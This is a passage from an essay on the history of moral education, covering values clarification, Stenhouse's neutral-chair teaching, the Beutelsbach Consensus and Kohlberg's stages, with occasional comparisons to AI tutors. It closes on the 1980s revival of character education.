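Taffee studied how the method had changed in its first ten years. He approached fourteen experts and interviewed the nine who agreed. Six were supporters, among them Raths, Harmin, Simon and Kirschenbaum, and three were critics. Taffee, who was a supporter himself, answered most of the questions before the interviews to find out where he might lead the interviewees. He concluded that the method had become more practical and now gave feelings a more explicit place, but that people were also raising many more doubts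 about it.

Kirschenbaum was responsible for much of the new emphasis on feelings. In a 1973 essay he objected to the word "criteria", because nobody could say how proud a person had to be of a belief, or how many alternatives were enough. He worried that teachers who judged whether students had met the standard would become moralisers of another kind. He preferred to call the seven "processes", which people can always get better at. He also softened the fifth from "public affirmation" to "appropriate sharing", since someone might value giving to charity anonymously, and affirming a belief in public has at times meant prison or death. The handbook had already moved prizing ahead of choosing, so students began with what they cared about and then considered the alternatives.

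Taffee also noticed that the clarifying response had largely dropped out of the founders' workshops for teachers, a change they do not seem to have announced. Planned group exercises still included clarifying questions, but the unplanned exchange between one adult and one student, where Raths had begun, was becoming rare. That exchange is the part of the method most like a student's conversation with an AI tutor.

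By 1978 the founders were also answering the charge of relativism. Ryan reports that in that year's edition of *Values and Teaching*, they denied that their method was value-free or that they thought all beliefs were equally good, though they still refused to treat any value as universal. The method still lost favor in schools. Kinnier, in *A Reconceptualization of Values Clarification*, describes a "meteoric rise" in the 1970s and a steep decline in the 1980s, and Kirschenbaum eventually joined the character educators. But he never gave up on using the method in counselling. Kirschenbaum (2013), in *Re-introducing values clarification to the helping professions*, points out that several later therapies use similar questions, and that one, acceptance and commitment therapy, includes values clarification by name.

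## The neutral teacher, from 1967

While values clarification spread through American schools, a team in England was trying a stricter kind of neutrality. Lawrence Stenhouse began directing the Humanities Curriculum Project in 1967. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, and the Schools Council, a public body that developed new courses, funded it. The government planned to raise the school leaving age from 15 to 16, and schools needed something worth teaching to pupils who would otherwise have left. The course was for 14- to 16-year-olds of average or below-average academic ability. Most were in secondary modern schools, which took children who had failed the entrance test for grammar school.

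John Elliott, in *A curriculum for the study of human affairs*, describes how little some teachers expected of these pupils. He taught in a secondary modern before joining Stenhouse's team, and when he was a student teacher, a senior colleague told him his job was to "keep the lid on the garbage can". Some schools had already replaced lectures with debates about human issues. The pupils were no longer bored, but in Elliott's experience the debates often made no progress because everyone defended the opinion they already held. Stenhouse wanted to give these pupils the kind of education he had received at Manchester Grammar School, where, he said, teachers invited pupils to question and judge what they learned.

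### Evidence packs and a neutral chair

The team chose nine themes, including war, the family, poverty, and law and order, and collected a pack of material on each. The packs held photographs, recordings and printed extracts, and a film-hire service supplemented them. The material included history and social science as well as poems, songs and paintings. Stenhouse called all of it "evidence", and he wanted pupils to treat even a factual extract as the work of someone with theories and values. He didn't want the teacher to supply information "in his own person", because the teacher's views would colour it. An AI tutor that writes its own summary of both sides of the abortion debate goes against this advice, even if it never gives an opinion.

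The teacher became a neutral chair. MacDonald (1975) reports in *Safari Profiles* that this worked best with a mixed-ability group of no more than 15, sitting in a circle but with desks. The chair listened, summarised, controlled interruptions and introduced new evidence when the discussion needed it, but did not express a view. In an ordinary lesson, the teacher checks that pupils understand a text before they discuss it. Stenhouse's team put discussion before understanding because they thought pupils would come to understand a difficult text by interpreting it together and finding out where their interpretations differed.

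The team gave teachers a list of questions to ask themselves while listening to recordings of their lessons. One was whether they interrupted silences because they had something to add, or only because they couldn't bear the strain. A class that learns that the teacher will always give in can use silence to make him do the work. Another was whether they asked "Do we all agree?" when they could have asked whether anyone saw it differently. The team was also wary of "Well done", because pupils might start working for the teacher's approval. Other questions were about tone of voice, gestures, and whether the teacher was introducing evidence to push the group towards his own opinion.

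Stenhouse derived the rule of neutrality from the course's aim, which was for pupils to understand human acts, social situations and the questions of value these raise. The team picked issues that divide pupils, parents and teachers and that evidence alone cannot settle, so the teacher had no expert answer to give. To understand such an issue, pupils have to express what they already think and test it against the evidence and other people's views. They are less likely to do this if the teacher takes a side. Rudduck (1988) explains in *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It* that the authority of the teacher's traditional role might give his view undue weight. Stenhouse concluded that the teacher should stay out of the argument but take responsibility for its quality.

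This derivation is weakest in its assumption about authority, which will be truer of some classes than others. Stenhouse's team partly allowed for this by asking for neutrality only "at this stage of education". Elliott went further, with a looser rule than the one Stenhouse tended to promote. He thought a teacher could give an opinion and still count as procedurally neutral, provided he made clear that it was as open to question as anyone else's and then ran the discussion impartially. But Elliott admitted that pupils find it hard to separate a teacher's opinion from his position of authority, so in practice he too would usually have kept his opinion to himself, at least early on.

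### How this differs from values clarification

In both methods the teacher avoids pushing an opinion, and people easily confuse them, but values clarification focuses on the individual student throughout. If the student with the sick grandmother brought her question to a neutral chair, he would probably turn it into one for the whole group, such as what families owe to their older members. He would give them a short story about a daughter who stays at home and some figures on who looks after the elderly. She might leave understanding much better why people disagree, but still not know whether to quit the team. Stenhouse could consider that lesson a success, but Raths would have thought it had hardly begun.

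In values clarification, the teacher accepts a student's answer and moves on, whereas the neutral chair has to make sure the group examines every view critically, including those he agrees with. Stenhouse's pupils could hold any opinion on abortion, but they had to listen to other people's reasons and explain how they had read the evidence. This makes his method more demanding and harder to accuse of treating every answer as equally good, but it offers less to a student who needs to make a decision soon.

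### What happened in the schools

Thirty-six schools in England and Wales tried the project between 1968 and 1970. MacDonald directed the evaluation, which began with case studies of the trial schools, then measured changes in pupils and surveyed how many schools had adopted the course. The case studies suggested that schools were much more authoritarian than they had realised, and that the method caused friction at every level. Results for individual pupils, teachers and schools ranged, in MacDonald's words, "from dismal failure to spectacular success".

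The tests suggested that pupils' language skills and self-esteem improved when their teachers had trained in the method. MacDonald himself called the test programme over-ambitious and "seriously flawed in execution", so this is weak evidence. Teachers who sought out the training may also have been better or keener to begin with. The project did not aim to improve language skills or self-esteem. Stenhouse refused to define understanding as a set of measurable outcomes, because he thought fixing the outcomes in advance would limit the inquiry. His refusal left the evaluators with no agreed way to tell whether pupils understood war or poverty any better.

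Elliott visited one school where pupils sat in silence whenever their teachers gave them evidence to read. The teachers suspected that the reading was too hard, but the pupils told Elliott in interviews that they disagreed with it and thought the teacher wouldn't like them to say so. Although the teacher had kept his opinion to himself, they assumed he agreed with the readings because he had handed them out. Elliott concluded that teachers had to explain the new rules to a class before neutrality could work.

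By January 1975 the publisher had sold about 7,100 packs at £36 each, and "The Family" and "War and Society" were the most popular. MacDonald considered adoption comparatively widespread. But research for the Schools Council, published in 1978, indicated that secondary schools rarely used the materials and the teaching strategy as Stenhouse had intended. Elliott blames the new comprehensive schools, which replaced grammar and secondary modern schools and had to prove themselves by examination results. He also argues that the fair test of the project is how far it deepened the insight of the teachers who did use it, which may be a reasonable aim for a curriculum but is a test almost any project could pass.

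### Objections to the neutral chair

Stenhouse's critics disagreed about what was wrong. MacDonald lists charges of "bourgeois indoctrination" from the left, "dangerous revolution" from the right and "ethical relativism" from academics. Some of the objections were good ones, and criticism from all sides doesn't show that a position is right.

The philosopher Mary Warnock objected that a teacher who never reaches a conclusion fails to show pupils what reaching one is like. Warnock (1975), in *The Neutral Teacher*, begins by remarking that most questions about neutrality seem to be empirical and practical. Her objection is partly of this kind, since it depends on how young people learn to reason. People often learn skilled work by watching someone do it, and they may learn to weigh up an argument in the same way. A pupil who has only ever heard an adult say "that's one view, what do others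 think?" may come to believe that intelligent people don't make up their minds.

Stenhouse's method partly addresses this objection. According to Rudduck, the chair is supposed to demonstrate courteous questioning and set standards for interpreting evidence, so pupils do watch an adult reason. They also read authors who argue for conclusions, and they are free to reach their own. But they don't see someone they know hear a strong objection and decide whether to change his mind. I think Warnock is right that this is a loss, but that doesn't mean the teacher has to argue for a conclusion on abortion. He could demonstrate this kind of reasoning on a question where less is at stake, or where the answer is clear, such as whether it is wrong to copy homework.

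Other critics say the neutrality was never real, because someone has to choose the topics and the evidence. *Why We Owe It to Students to Take Partisan Stands* (2018) makes the strongest form of this argument and quotes the American educator George Counts, who told progressive teachers in 1932 that "complete impartiality is utterly impossible". According to this argument, students don't notice the influence of a teacher who claims to be neutral, so they have less chance to resist it than if the teacher admitted to a position.

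Stenhouse asked teachers to be neutral on the issue under discussion but "committed to certain procedural values", such as listening and giving reasons. He also took precautions against slanted evidence. The packs were only a starting collection, pupils could add their own material, and teachers had a list of questions for checking how they chose and used each item. These precautions can make the selection less one-sided, though not impartial, and impartiality may still be worth aiming at even though nobody can fully reach it. Announcing a position doesn't solve the problem either, because a teacher who tells the class how she votes may still not notice which articles she left out.

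The most serious charge was that pupils may learn that racism is an acceptable option if a teacher chairs a discussion of it without taking a side. The team cautiously tried a pack on race in six schools, mainly to test an earlier researcher's conclusion that teaching about race increases prejudice. MacDonald reports that the results did not confirm it. Bagley, in *Teaching About Race Relations*, describes an evaluation of the pack in which pupils became moderately more tolerant when specially trained teachers acted as neutral chairs. The team and the schools wanted to continue, but the Schools Council blocked them after consulting the Race Relations Board, which was hostile to the project. A *Book Review* of a volume on Stenhouse's work also mentions widespread unease among the teachers' unions.

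These results count against the fear that neutral discussion makes pupils more racist. They don't show that a teacher who openly opposed racism would have done worse, and six schools with specially trained teachers are a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. They also don't address the objection that it is wrong to treat racial equality as an open question, whatever the effect on attitudes, since a black pupil in such a class might have to listen while her classmates debated whether she was their equal.

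Stenhouse's rules partly protect her. The chair must treat all students with equal respect, so he cannot be neutral about an insult, or about a proposal that some pupils deserve less of a hearing. But a pupil could still argue politely for a racist policy. In its list, the team asked teachers whether they always encouraged minority opinions, and in a mostly tolerant class the racist opinion is the minority one. Neutrality works for abortion because the chair has good reason to treat the question as open, but the rule gives him no way to decide which questions should count as open. The team's test was whether people are in fact divided, which would have let in a good deal of racism in the Britain of 1970.

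### The Beutelsbach Consensus

Stenhouse's project also influenced a debate about open curricula in West Germany, where radical reformers called it bourgeois. German educators were deeply divided over what political education was for. In 1976 a state agency for civic education brought some of them together at Beutelsbach, a small town near Stuttgart. They did not agree on what schools should teach, but Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, thought that they shared three principles about how to teach it:

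1. Teachers must not overwhelm pupils. They may not use any means to catch pupils off guard and press desirable opinions on them, because this stops pupils from judging for themselves.
2. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in the classroom.
3. Pupils must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing the situation in line with those interests.

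Wehling meant the principles as a proposal, so he published them in 1977 under a title that ended in a question mark. They have since become the generally accepted basis of civics teaching in Germany, and the federal agency for civic education reprinted his text in a volume on the consensus (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, 2016). Some people complained that the principles were merely formal and let educators avoid correcting the content of their own teaching. Wehling replied that the aim was only a minimal consensus (reproduced in Berufsbildung NRW, *Beutelsbacher Konsens*).

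None of the three principles requires teachers to hide their opinions. A teacher who says she opposes abortion, and then makes sure the class hears the best case on the other side, breaks Stenhouse's rule but can satisfy all three. This meets part of Warnock's objection, because pupils can see an adult reach a conclusion. Under the second principle, she must also raise any serious position the class has overlooked, so silence alone is not enough. But the principle does not specify how much support a view needs, among scholars or politicians, before a question counts as controversial.

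The third principle is closer to values clarification, because pupils are meant to consider what they themselves want and act on it. Like Raths's criteria, it mentions the pupil's own interests but no one else's.

### Should teachers say what they think?

In the largest study relevant to this question, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy followed 1,001 US high-school students between 2005 and 2009. They published the results in *The Political Classroom* (2015). University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Politics In The Classroom* lists the sample as 21 teachers in 35 schools, but the two numbers are almost certainly reversed. The researchers compared classes that used well-run discussions of political issues with classes where the teacher lectured or led most of the discussion.

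*Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, by Hess and McAvoy, describes a difficulty that Stenhouse would have recognised. Schools should give students a nonpartisan political education, but they also have to prepare them for a highly partisan political world. Hess and McAvoy call this the "political education paradox" and treat the teacher's response to it as a matter of ethical judgement. Heterodox Academy reports that students in the classes with the best discussions were much more likely than the others to stress the importance of considering other points of view before deciding. Their teachers had taught the habits of civil discussion and given them many chances to practise.

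Students generally accepted teachers who shared a political opinion, but objected to teachers who pushed one. This fits Elliott's looser rule better than Stenhouse's strict one, and suggests that what a teacher does after giving an opinion matters more than whether she gives it. But people are often poor judges of what has influenced them, so students' approval is not evidence that the opinion left them unaffected. A student who has adopted a teacher's view may sincerely believe that she reached it on her own.

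Hess and McAvoy did not randomly assign teachers to disclose their views or keep them private. Teachers who disclose may be more confident, or may work in schools where most families agree with them, and either could explain a difference between their students and others. The comparison between kinds of class has the same problem, because a school with skilled discussion leaders probably has other advantages. To find out what disclosure does, researchers would need to have the same teachers share their opinion with some randomly chosen classes and withhold it from the rest, then measure what the students believed and how well they could explain the opposing view.

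## The case against values clarification, 1971 to 1993

Critics were much harder on values clarification than on the neutral chair. Parents complained that teachers were telling children they could believe anything they liked. Philosophers criticized the method in detail in education journals, and Kohlberg, who had a rival method, called it a cop-out. For most of the 1970s, the argument was about what the method must be teaching children. Reviewers didn't go through the studies to see what it changed until towards the end of the decade.

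### The charge of relativism

In his 1971 lecture *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg described a junior-high-school teacher who often discussed cheating with her class. She thought each pupil had to follow his own convictions, provided he was sincere. "I always get defeated," she said, "because they still argue cheating is all right." Kohlberg thought her own view had put her in this position. If everyone has their own values and nobody's are better than anyone else's, a pupil caught cheating can say that his values permit it, and a consistent teacher has to give in.

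The founders' own lesson on honesty in tests, in which Ginger asks whether students may decide to cheat, ran into the same problem. The problem is clearer earlier in the lesson, when Tracy suggests being honest in some situations and not in others, which is roughly how Hartshorne and May found that children behave. Sam objects that you have to be all one way or the other. This is the nearest anyone comes to an argument, but the teacher stops him because the class is still listing alternatives. The teacher says small groups can later discuss whether they are able to make a choice and want to act on it, but he does not propose discussing whether Sam is right.

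Opponents of the method have long cited the exchange. The Objective Standard, a magazine that promotes Ayn Rand's philosophy, reprints part of it as a typical lesson of the 1960s, with the students sitting in a circle on the floor. But the exchange comes from a book for teachers, so it is evidence of what the founders recommended, not of what happened in classrooms.

Kazepides thought that the method had reduced "valuable" to "valued". If you ask someone who has met all seven criteria why their choice is valuable, they can only answer that they value it. He thought the problem was evident in the name "values clarification", since people can be perfectly clear about a bad idea without ever examining whether it is correct or worthwhile.

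Critics regularly brought up Hitler. Suttle argued that nothing in the method would have discouraged him, and Craig (1981) wrote in *Some problems with values clarification* that it made Hitler's values as defensible as those of Jesus. A commentator in Education Week (1990) complained that such programmes taught students to regard liking genocide as much the same as liking broccoli. The comparison is crude, but the reasoning is sound, because someone can choose cruelty freely after considering the alternatives, take pride in it and practise it for years. The founders did ask students to weigh the consequences, but as Ryan points out, they never said whether these were the consequences for oneself, other people or society. A fourteen-year-old who ranks her favourite activities is not on the way to cruelty as a result, but the method gives her no way to tell good choices from bad ones, so some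 other part of her education has to.

Kohlberg thought the relativism came from confusing the claim that people hold different moral values, which social scientists can check, with the claim that no moral value is justified for everyone, which doesn't follow from the first. A graduate student of his said that a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, because if there is any universal human value, it is life. Kohlberg asked her whether there was such a value. "No," she said, "all values are relative to your culture." Similarly, a class that votes on whether cheating is acceptable learns that people differ, and if the teacher then declines to comment, students may infer that there is nothing to be right or wrong about. This is plausible, but apart from anecdotes like the one about the defeated teacher, these critics offered little evidence that students did infer it.

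### Wagner's dilemma

Sidney Simon, a founder of values clarification, maintained that his method was free of indoctrination. Wagner (1981) replied in *Simon, Indoctrination and Ethical Relativism* that the method was either indoctrination or not moral education.

The first possibility is that the method carries no moral doctrine. Wagner holds that moral education has to deal with decisions that have immediate moral consequences. Deciding whether to beat a child always has such consequences, while choosing between a Lincoln and a Volkswagen usually doesn't. To tell these decisions apart, a teacher needs a standard of right and wrong, which a method without doctrine can't provide. It therefore treats every choice like the choice of a soft drink, where students try several, notice which they enjoy most, and check whether they tend to buy it. This is a sensible way to choose a drink, but Wagner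 remarks that even the Marquis de Sade argued for his opinions about morality, and so accepted that moral claims need reasons.

Now suppose that the method does carry a doctrine. Wagner's argument then runs like this:

1. Simon admits that teachers have to initiate children into the valuing process, so children do not come to it naturally.
2. The 1972 handbook tells teachers that the problems they discuss have no right answer, and teachers treat every value as equally worthwhile if the student truly prefers it.
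3. Children who go through session after session of this will conclude that an act is right simply because somebody prefers it.
4. Nobody gives them reasons for this conclusion, and they never learn how to look for faults in it.
5. To indoctrinate people is to cause them to hold a belief that they cannot justify. The method therefore indoctrinates.

The argument has weak points. Wagner mislabels the hidden doctrine as ethical egoism. An egoist thinks that people ought to do what serves their own interests, and can believe that there is a right answer about what that is. Wagner is describing relativism at the level of the individual. He also gives no evidence for his third step, which is a prediction about children. His definition of indoctrination is too wide, since most six-year-olds who believe that the earth goes round the sun cannot justify it either. The charge is harder to prove under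 a narrower definition, on which the teaching has to bypass or shut out reasons. However, the founders' advice against asking students "why" supports the charge even then, because it did keep reasons out of the conversation.

Other critics had better evidence that the method was not neutral. The founders had said that no values were right for everyone, yet they treated eight kinds of behaviour, including apathy and flightiness, as symptoms to be cured. Suttle found a matching set of virtues in their writings, including purposefulness, productivity, zestfulness and "manageability", which is mainly of value to teachers. Kazepides quotes the founders as saying that, by their own values, it is "bad" not to use the valuing process.

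The questions and worksheets could also favour particular answers. *A Study of Teacher Student Interaction in Two Models of Moral Education* (Nelson, 1989) summarises an objection from John Stewart, who published one of the first full critiques in 1975. Stewart noticed that asking "Are you doing anything about that idea?" passes judgement on a student who is doing nothing. Another critic, Richard Baer, described a worksheet on pregnancy that listed abortion and adoption as the only options, leaving out keeping the child. Whoever writes the list of options has a good deal of influence over the answer, and this is just as true when an AI tutor offers a student three ways of thinking about abortion.

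### Trivial questions and private ones

Alan Lockwood, a specialist in social studies teaching, also began publishing criticism in 1975. He complained that the exercises mixed moral questions with questions of taste. Students might clarify their values about capital punishment and then about their favourite occupation, with nothing to mark the difference. Ryan found the same mixture in the handbook's opening list of questions, which includes whether to live with someone before marriage, whether marijuana is harmful, and whether to grow one's hair longer. The marijuana question is largely factual, so a student who asked it would need information more than clarification.

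Lockwood also made a subtler objection, about people whose values conflict. The founders counted something as a value only if a person acted on it repeatedly and consistently. The student with the sick grandmother cannot act consistently on both loyalty to her team and care for her family, because they require the same afternoons. By the founders' definition, at least one of them is not yet a value, so she has no conflict of values, even though she still has to choose between them.

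Lockwood also thought that values clarification was Carl Rogers's therapy under another name. Both assumed that the modern world was confusing, relied on an accepting, nonjudgmental adult, and aimed to help people trust their own decisions. Nelson later tested part of this comparison. He took sample conversations from the literature on values clarification and on Kohlberg's method, and had trained coders rate the teachers' replies for empathy, respect and genuineness, the qualities that Rogers thought a helper needed. The most common rating was low, more than half of the replies did not fit the scales, and the two methods did not differ significantly. So the aims resembled those of therapy, but teachers who copied the sample conversations would have made poor therapists, mostly because they asked so many questions. Nelson warns that under constant questioning a student may come to think that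 answering is all they have to do, which could also happen with AI tutors that reply to everything with a question.

Craig objected on privacy grounds that the exercises had students disclose anything from their sexual preferences to their family relationships. The right to pass was supposed to protect them, but Lockwood replied that this ignored peer pressure and the wish to please a teacher. A student who passes after everyone else has answered also reveals something by passing. Stewart argued that pressure can keep students silent as well. Students with unpopular beliefs are unlikely to announce them, so those beliefs fail the method's test of public affirmation and the students get no help with them. A private chatbot removes the classmates but not the wish to please, and it may keep a record of what the student tells it.

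### What the founders could answer

Supporters did not always answer the criticism directly. Kirschenbaum's contribution to one debate listed nine advantages of the method, such as its practical exercises and its ease of use. But the founders did have replies, and some are sound.

The founders of values clarification were not relativists themselves. The 1978 edition of *Values and Teaching* denied that all beliefs were equally good, complained of corruption during the Vietnam War and called for young people to reconsider their attitudes to drugs. The founders were confident in some convictions but, as Ryan quotes them, left open "a tiny hole of possibility" that they were wrong, which is mild uncertainty rather than relativism. Kirschenbaum named freedom, justice, equality and rationality as values on which the method depended. J. J. Brummer, who defended the method in 1984, argued that teachers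 should promote only the values that the inquiry itself requires and trust people to choose wisely about the rest.

This lets the founders escape the second half of Wagner's dilemma. A teacher can use a method that includes a modest doctrine without indoctrinating anyone, provided the teacher admits to the doctrine and gives reasons for it. Ryan objected that the founders never explained what they meant by justice, or what should happen when freedom and equality conflict. That is true, but every form of moral education faces this difficulty. The larger problem is that the admission came too late to change the lessons. Once justice is on the list, the teacher can tell Ginger that cheating is unfair to the students who don't cheat, but in the book he gives her no such reason. The charge of relativism therefore applies to what the students heard, though not to what the founders believed.

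Supporters could also accept the first half of the dilemma and say that values clarification was never meant to be the whole of moral education. Kohlberg called the approach a valuable part of the social studies curriculum and objected only to treating it as sufficient. The grandmother question is an example of what it is good for. Ryan thought the founders could not use this defence because they had offered their method as a replacement for "moralizing", and judging by their books, he was right. A teacher who uses the exercises for choices of that kind and handles cheating in some other way can still use it.

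Neither reply addresses Kazepides's point. Suttle explained it by distinguishing what people value, how they came to value it, and why. The founders said explicitly that they cared about the "how" and not the "what", and they almost entirely left out the "why".

### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg's alternative focused on how people reason about right and wrong. He agreed that teachers should not hand out a fixed list of virtues, but thought some ways of reasoning were better than others. He studied this reasoning by telling people stories that posed moral dilemmas. In the best known, a druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose of a drug made with $200 worth of radium. Heinz, whose wife is dying, can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. In a national survey, 75% of American adults said this was wrong, though most said they might do it themselves. Kohlberg was less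 interested in people's verdicts than in their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. The table adds an invented reason at each stage for not letting a friend copy homework.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason not to share the homework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment and obeying those with power | "We'd both get detention." |
| 2 | Meeting one's own needs and trading favours | "He's never done anything for me." |
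| 3 | Pleasing others and being thought good | "My teacher would be disappointed in me." |
| 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping order | "It's against the rules, and a school needs rules." |
| 5 | Respecting rights and rules that people have agreed on | "We all took on the assignment on the same terms." |
| 6 | Following universal principles of justice | "I'd be treating the people who did the work as if they didn't matter." |

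People at most stages can also find reasons to share the homework. Someone at stage 2 might share it because the friend may return the favour, and someone at stage 3 because a good friend helps. A stage describes the form of someone's reasoning and does not determine the conclusion.

Kohlberg developed the scheme by interviewing 75 American boys from early adolescence onwards, and then tried similar stories in other countries. He asked boys in Taiwan whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said he should, because he would have to pay for an expensive funeral if she died. In an aboriginal Atayal village, where funerals cost less, boys said the man should steal the food because he needed his wife to cook. Kohlberg counted both answers as stage 2. He reported the same order of stages in Mexico and in villages in Turkey and Yucatán, although children there moved through them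 more slowly. According to him, people never skip a stage, and about half of a person's thinking is at a single stage.

Kohlberg announced this, "with due modesty", as a solution to a problem that had plagued philosophers for three thousand years. It isn't quite a solution, because even if children everywhere develop in one direction, the later stages need not be better than the earlier ones. People also grow more set in their ways with age. Kohlberg's better argument was that each stage draws a distinction that the one before it missed, as an improved scientific theory does. At ten, a boy called Tommy rated the lives of several unimportant people above that of one important person because together they would own more furniture. Learning to separate the worth of a life from the worth of its possessions is surely progress. The case for stage 6 over stage 5 is much less obvious, and Kohlberg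 later dropped stage 6 from his scoring manual because he found too few people who reasoned that way. His first sample also contained no girls, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan started from this fact in a well-known criticism in the 1980s.

### Arguing one stage up

The theory implied that most moral lectures are wasted. Kohlberg's six-year-old son once told him that people refrain from stealing only because they are afraid of the police. Kohlberg explained that most people think stealing is wrong and would not want others to take things from them. The boy said he just didn't see it, and that not stealing would be "sort of crazy" if there were no police.

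Experiments by Kohlberg and his colleagues suggested that children understand reasoning at every stage up to their own and often at the next one, and that they tend to prefer the highest stage they can follow. A teacher should therefore begin by unsettling students with a case they cannot resolve by their usual way of thinking. She then has students at stage 2 argue with those at stage 3, and supports and clarifies the stage 3 arguments. With a new dilemma, she has the stage 3 students argue with those at stage 4.

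Asked the homework question, one student might say he would share because his friend would owe him. Another might answer that their teacher trusts them. The neutral chair would treat these as two views for the group to examine, and a teacher trained in values clarification would accept both. Kohlberg's teacher would help the second student make her case, steering the class toward more advanced reasoning without telling them whether Heinz should steal the drug. The method also depends on classmates who reason at slightly different levels. An AI tutor working with one student would have to guess his stage from a few messages and then supply the more advanced argument itself.

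Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's doctoral students, tested the method in classrooms. By Kohlberg's account, 35% of the students in the junior high and high school groups moved up a stage over four months, compared with 5% in the control groups. If those students each rose exactly one stage and the others did not move, the average gain was 0.35 of a stage with the discussions and 0.05 without, a difference of 0.3.

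### Does better reasoning change behaviour?

Kohlberg claimed that moral reasoning influences behavior, at least near the top of his scale. In one study, a hundred sixth-graders took tests in which they could cheat. Among those below stage 5, 75% cheated, compared with 20% of those at stage 5 or 6. College students showed a similar gap, 42% against 11%. However, few children of eleven or twelve reason at stage 5, so the 20% figure is probably based on only a handful of children. Kohlberg also held that advanced moral reasoning requires advanced logical reasoning, and Hartshorne and May had found that more intelligent children cheated less. Some of the difference may therefore be due to intelligence.

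Kohlberg's figures on a sit-in at the University of California, Berkeley, are odder. About 80% of the students at stage 6 took part, as did about 50% of those at stage 5, only 10% of those at stages 3 and 4, and about 60% of those at stage 2. He said that the stage 2 students were confused and acting for different reasons. If he was right, someone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell the most advanced students from some of the least advanced.

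In a 1993 research review for ASCD, James Leming reported only weak associations overall between moral reasoning and behaviour. One study of fourth- and eighth-graders found more conduct problems at stage 2 than at stage 1 or stage 3. This may be because a child at stage 1 obeys out of fear of punishment, while a child at stage 2 has begun to ask what they gain by obeying. If the link is causal, a teacher who moves a class from stage 1 to stage 2 can expect more conduct problems.

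Kohlberg had called the classroom discussions only a "way station", and in the late 1970s he shifted his attention from individual reasoning to the rules a group makes for itself. In his "just community" schools, students and teachers debated real problems, agreed on norms and enforced them together. Leming describes a four-year study of one small alternative school in Massachusetts, where race relations improved and stealing and absence fell. Behaviour around drugs did not improve, because the students never agreed with the teachers that a norm was needed. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single unusual school.

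### What the outcome reviews found

Researchers could test the founders' prediction that students who clarified their values would become more purposeful. An early pilot project, reported in 1962, claimed success with 82% of the students, but that figure means little without a comparison group of similar students who were not taught with the method. As late as 2013, Kirschenbaum was still describing the same benefits in much the same words.

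Lockwood, who had been attacking the theory for three years, reviewed the research in 1978. Nelson reports that he kept only studies with a sound design, a large enough sample and clear statistics. Few of these tested the founders' prediction. Most measured self-esteem, self-concept or personal adjustment, and Lockwood concluded that the method probably had no effect on them. He found tentative signs, however, that it improved classroom behaviour and perhaps reading.

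Leming's first review, in 1981, also screened studies strictly. According to Nelson, only values clarification and Kohlberg's method had any studies left, and values clarification had few. Leming too found some support for changes in behaviour among elementary pupils, but none for changes in values, self-concept, thinking or dogmatism. Many of the studies relied on teachers' reports, and he considered the method's central effect too diffuse to measure accurately.

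By 1993 Leming was more definite. Studies of values clarification had measured many outcomes, and for any one of them, they seldom found the predicted change in more than 20% of cases. Dilemma discussion did far better on its own measure. In about 80% of semester-long studies, students' reasoning rose by an average of a quarter to half a stage, which fits Blatt's early results. But none of these studies measured students' behavior, and Leming judged the method of little practical use for influencing it.

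A success rate of 20% does not by itself show that the method failed, because counting significant results is a blunt way to judge it. In a study with 50 students in the programme and 50 outside it, the chance of finding a significant change in the predicted direction is 2.5% if the programme does nothing. The chance rises to about 17% if the programme raises the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and to about 70% if it raises the average by half a standard deviation. A small, real benefit would therefore produce a success rate just under 20%. A useless method could produce the same rate if researchers tested many outcomes and wrote up only the ones that came out well. The reviews do make a large and dependable benefit very unlikely.

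Supporters answered that the measures were poor and the programmes too short to change anyone's values. The objection to the measures has some merit. Kohlberg's students spent a semester arguing about moral dilemmas and were then tested on that skill. Researchers judged values clarification by whether it raised self-esteem or reduced dogmatism, which are much further from what its exercises practised, so comparing 80% with 20% is unfair. The objection about length is weaker. A semester was long enough for Kohlberg's method to show some effect. The founders of values clarification had themselves recommended exchanges of two or three minutes, and they should have predicted less if the method needed years.

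Evaluations of drug education tested a related approach by its effect on behaviour. In the early and mid-1970s, many American programmes stopped lecturing about the dangers of drugs and worked instead on students' feelings, attitudes and decision-making. Not all of them used values clarification, but their designers also hoped that young people who thought their choices through would choose better. Reviewers found that students' knowledge of drugs increased, their attitudes changed less, and their use of drugs and alcohol changed little or not at all.

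The programmes that replaced these in the 1980s had more success. Students learned to recognise pressure from friends, practised refusing in role-plays, and built a shared expectation that people like them did not take drugs. In one evaluation, six lessons reduced smoking. In another, eight lessons reduced alcohol and tobacco use in junior high schools, although the effect on alcohol did not last. Both these lessons and the failed scare lectures of the 1960s assumed that students should not smoke, so the practice in saying no probably mattered more than the message.

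## Character education returns and is put to trial, 1985 to 2026

The lessons that taught teenagers to refuse cigarettes belonged to a wider change of mood. By the mid-1980s a group of American educators wanted schools to teach virtues openly again, as they had in the 1920s. William Bennett, who became US secretary of education in 1985, gave the cause political weight. Edward Wynne, a professor of education in Chicago, wrote an early manifesto for it, and Kevin Ryan, Thomas Lickona and William Kilpatrick took it to teachers and parents. (This Kilpatrick wrote *Why Johnny Can't Tell Right from Wrong* in 1992. He is not the Columbia philosopher who disagreed with Mark May about honesty.)

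### Wynne's "great tradition"

In *The Great Tradition in Education* (1985), Wynne argued that most cultures in history had put moral teaching ahead of knowledge and skills, and that American schools had broken with this tradition. He thought the break especially serious because young people were in trouble. His graph of young white Americans showed that suicide, homicide and births outside marriage had all become more common since the early 1950s. In 16 of the previous 17 Gallup polls on education, discipline had been the public's most frequent complaint about schools.

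None of this shows that schools caused the trouble. The rise began more than ten years before *Values and Teaching* came out, so values clarification cannot have started it. Character education curricula had dwindled by then, which fits Wynne's case better, but much else had changed too. His caption links such disorder to the spread of cities. It also calls the rates the highest in American history since 1607, although his figures start in 1914. An essay from the Catholic Education Resource Center puts more of the blame on the 1960s. It says that after the assassinations, Vietnam and Watergate, many educators were ashamed of American culture and preferred students to start from scratch rather than inherit it. That may explain why teachers liked the new methods, but it doesn't show how the methods affected students.

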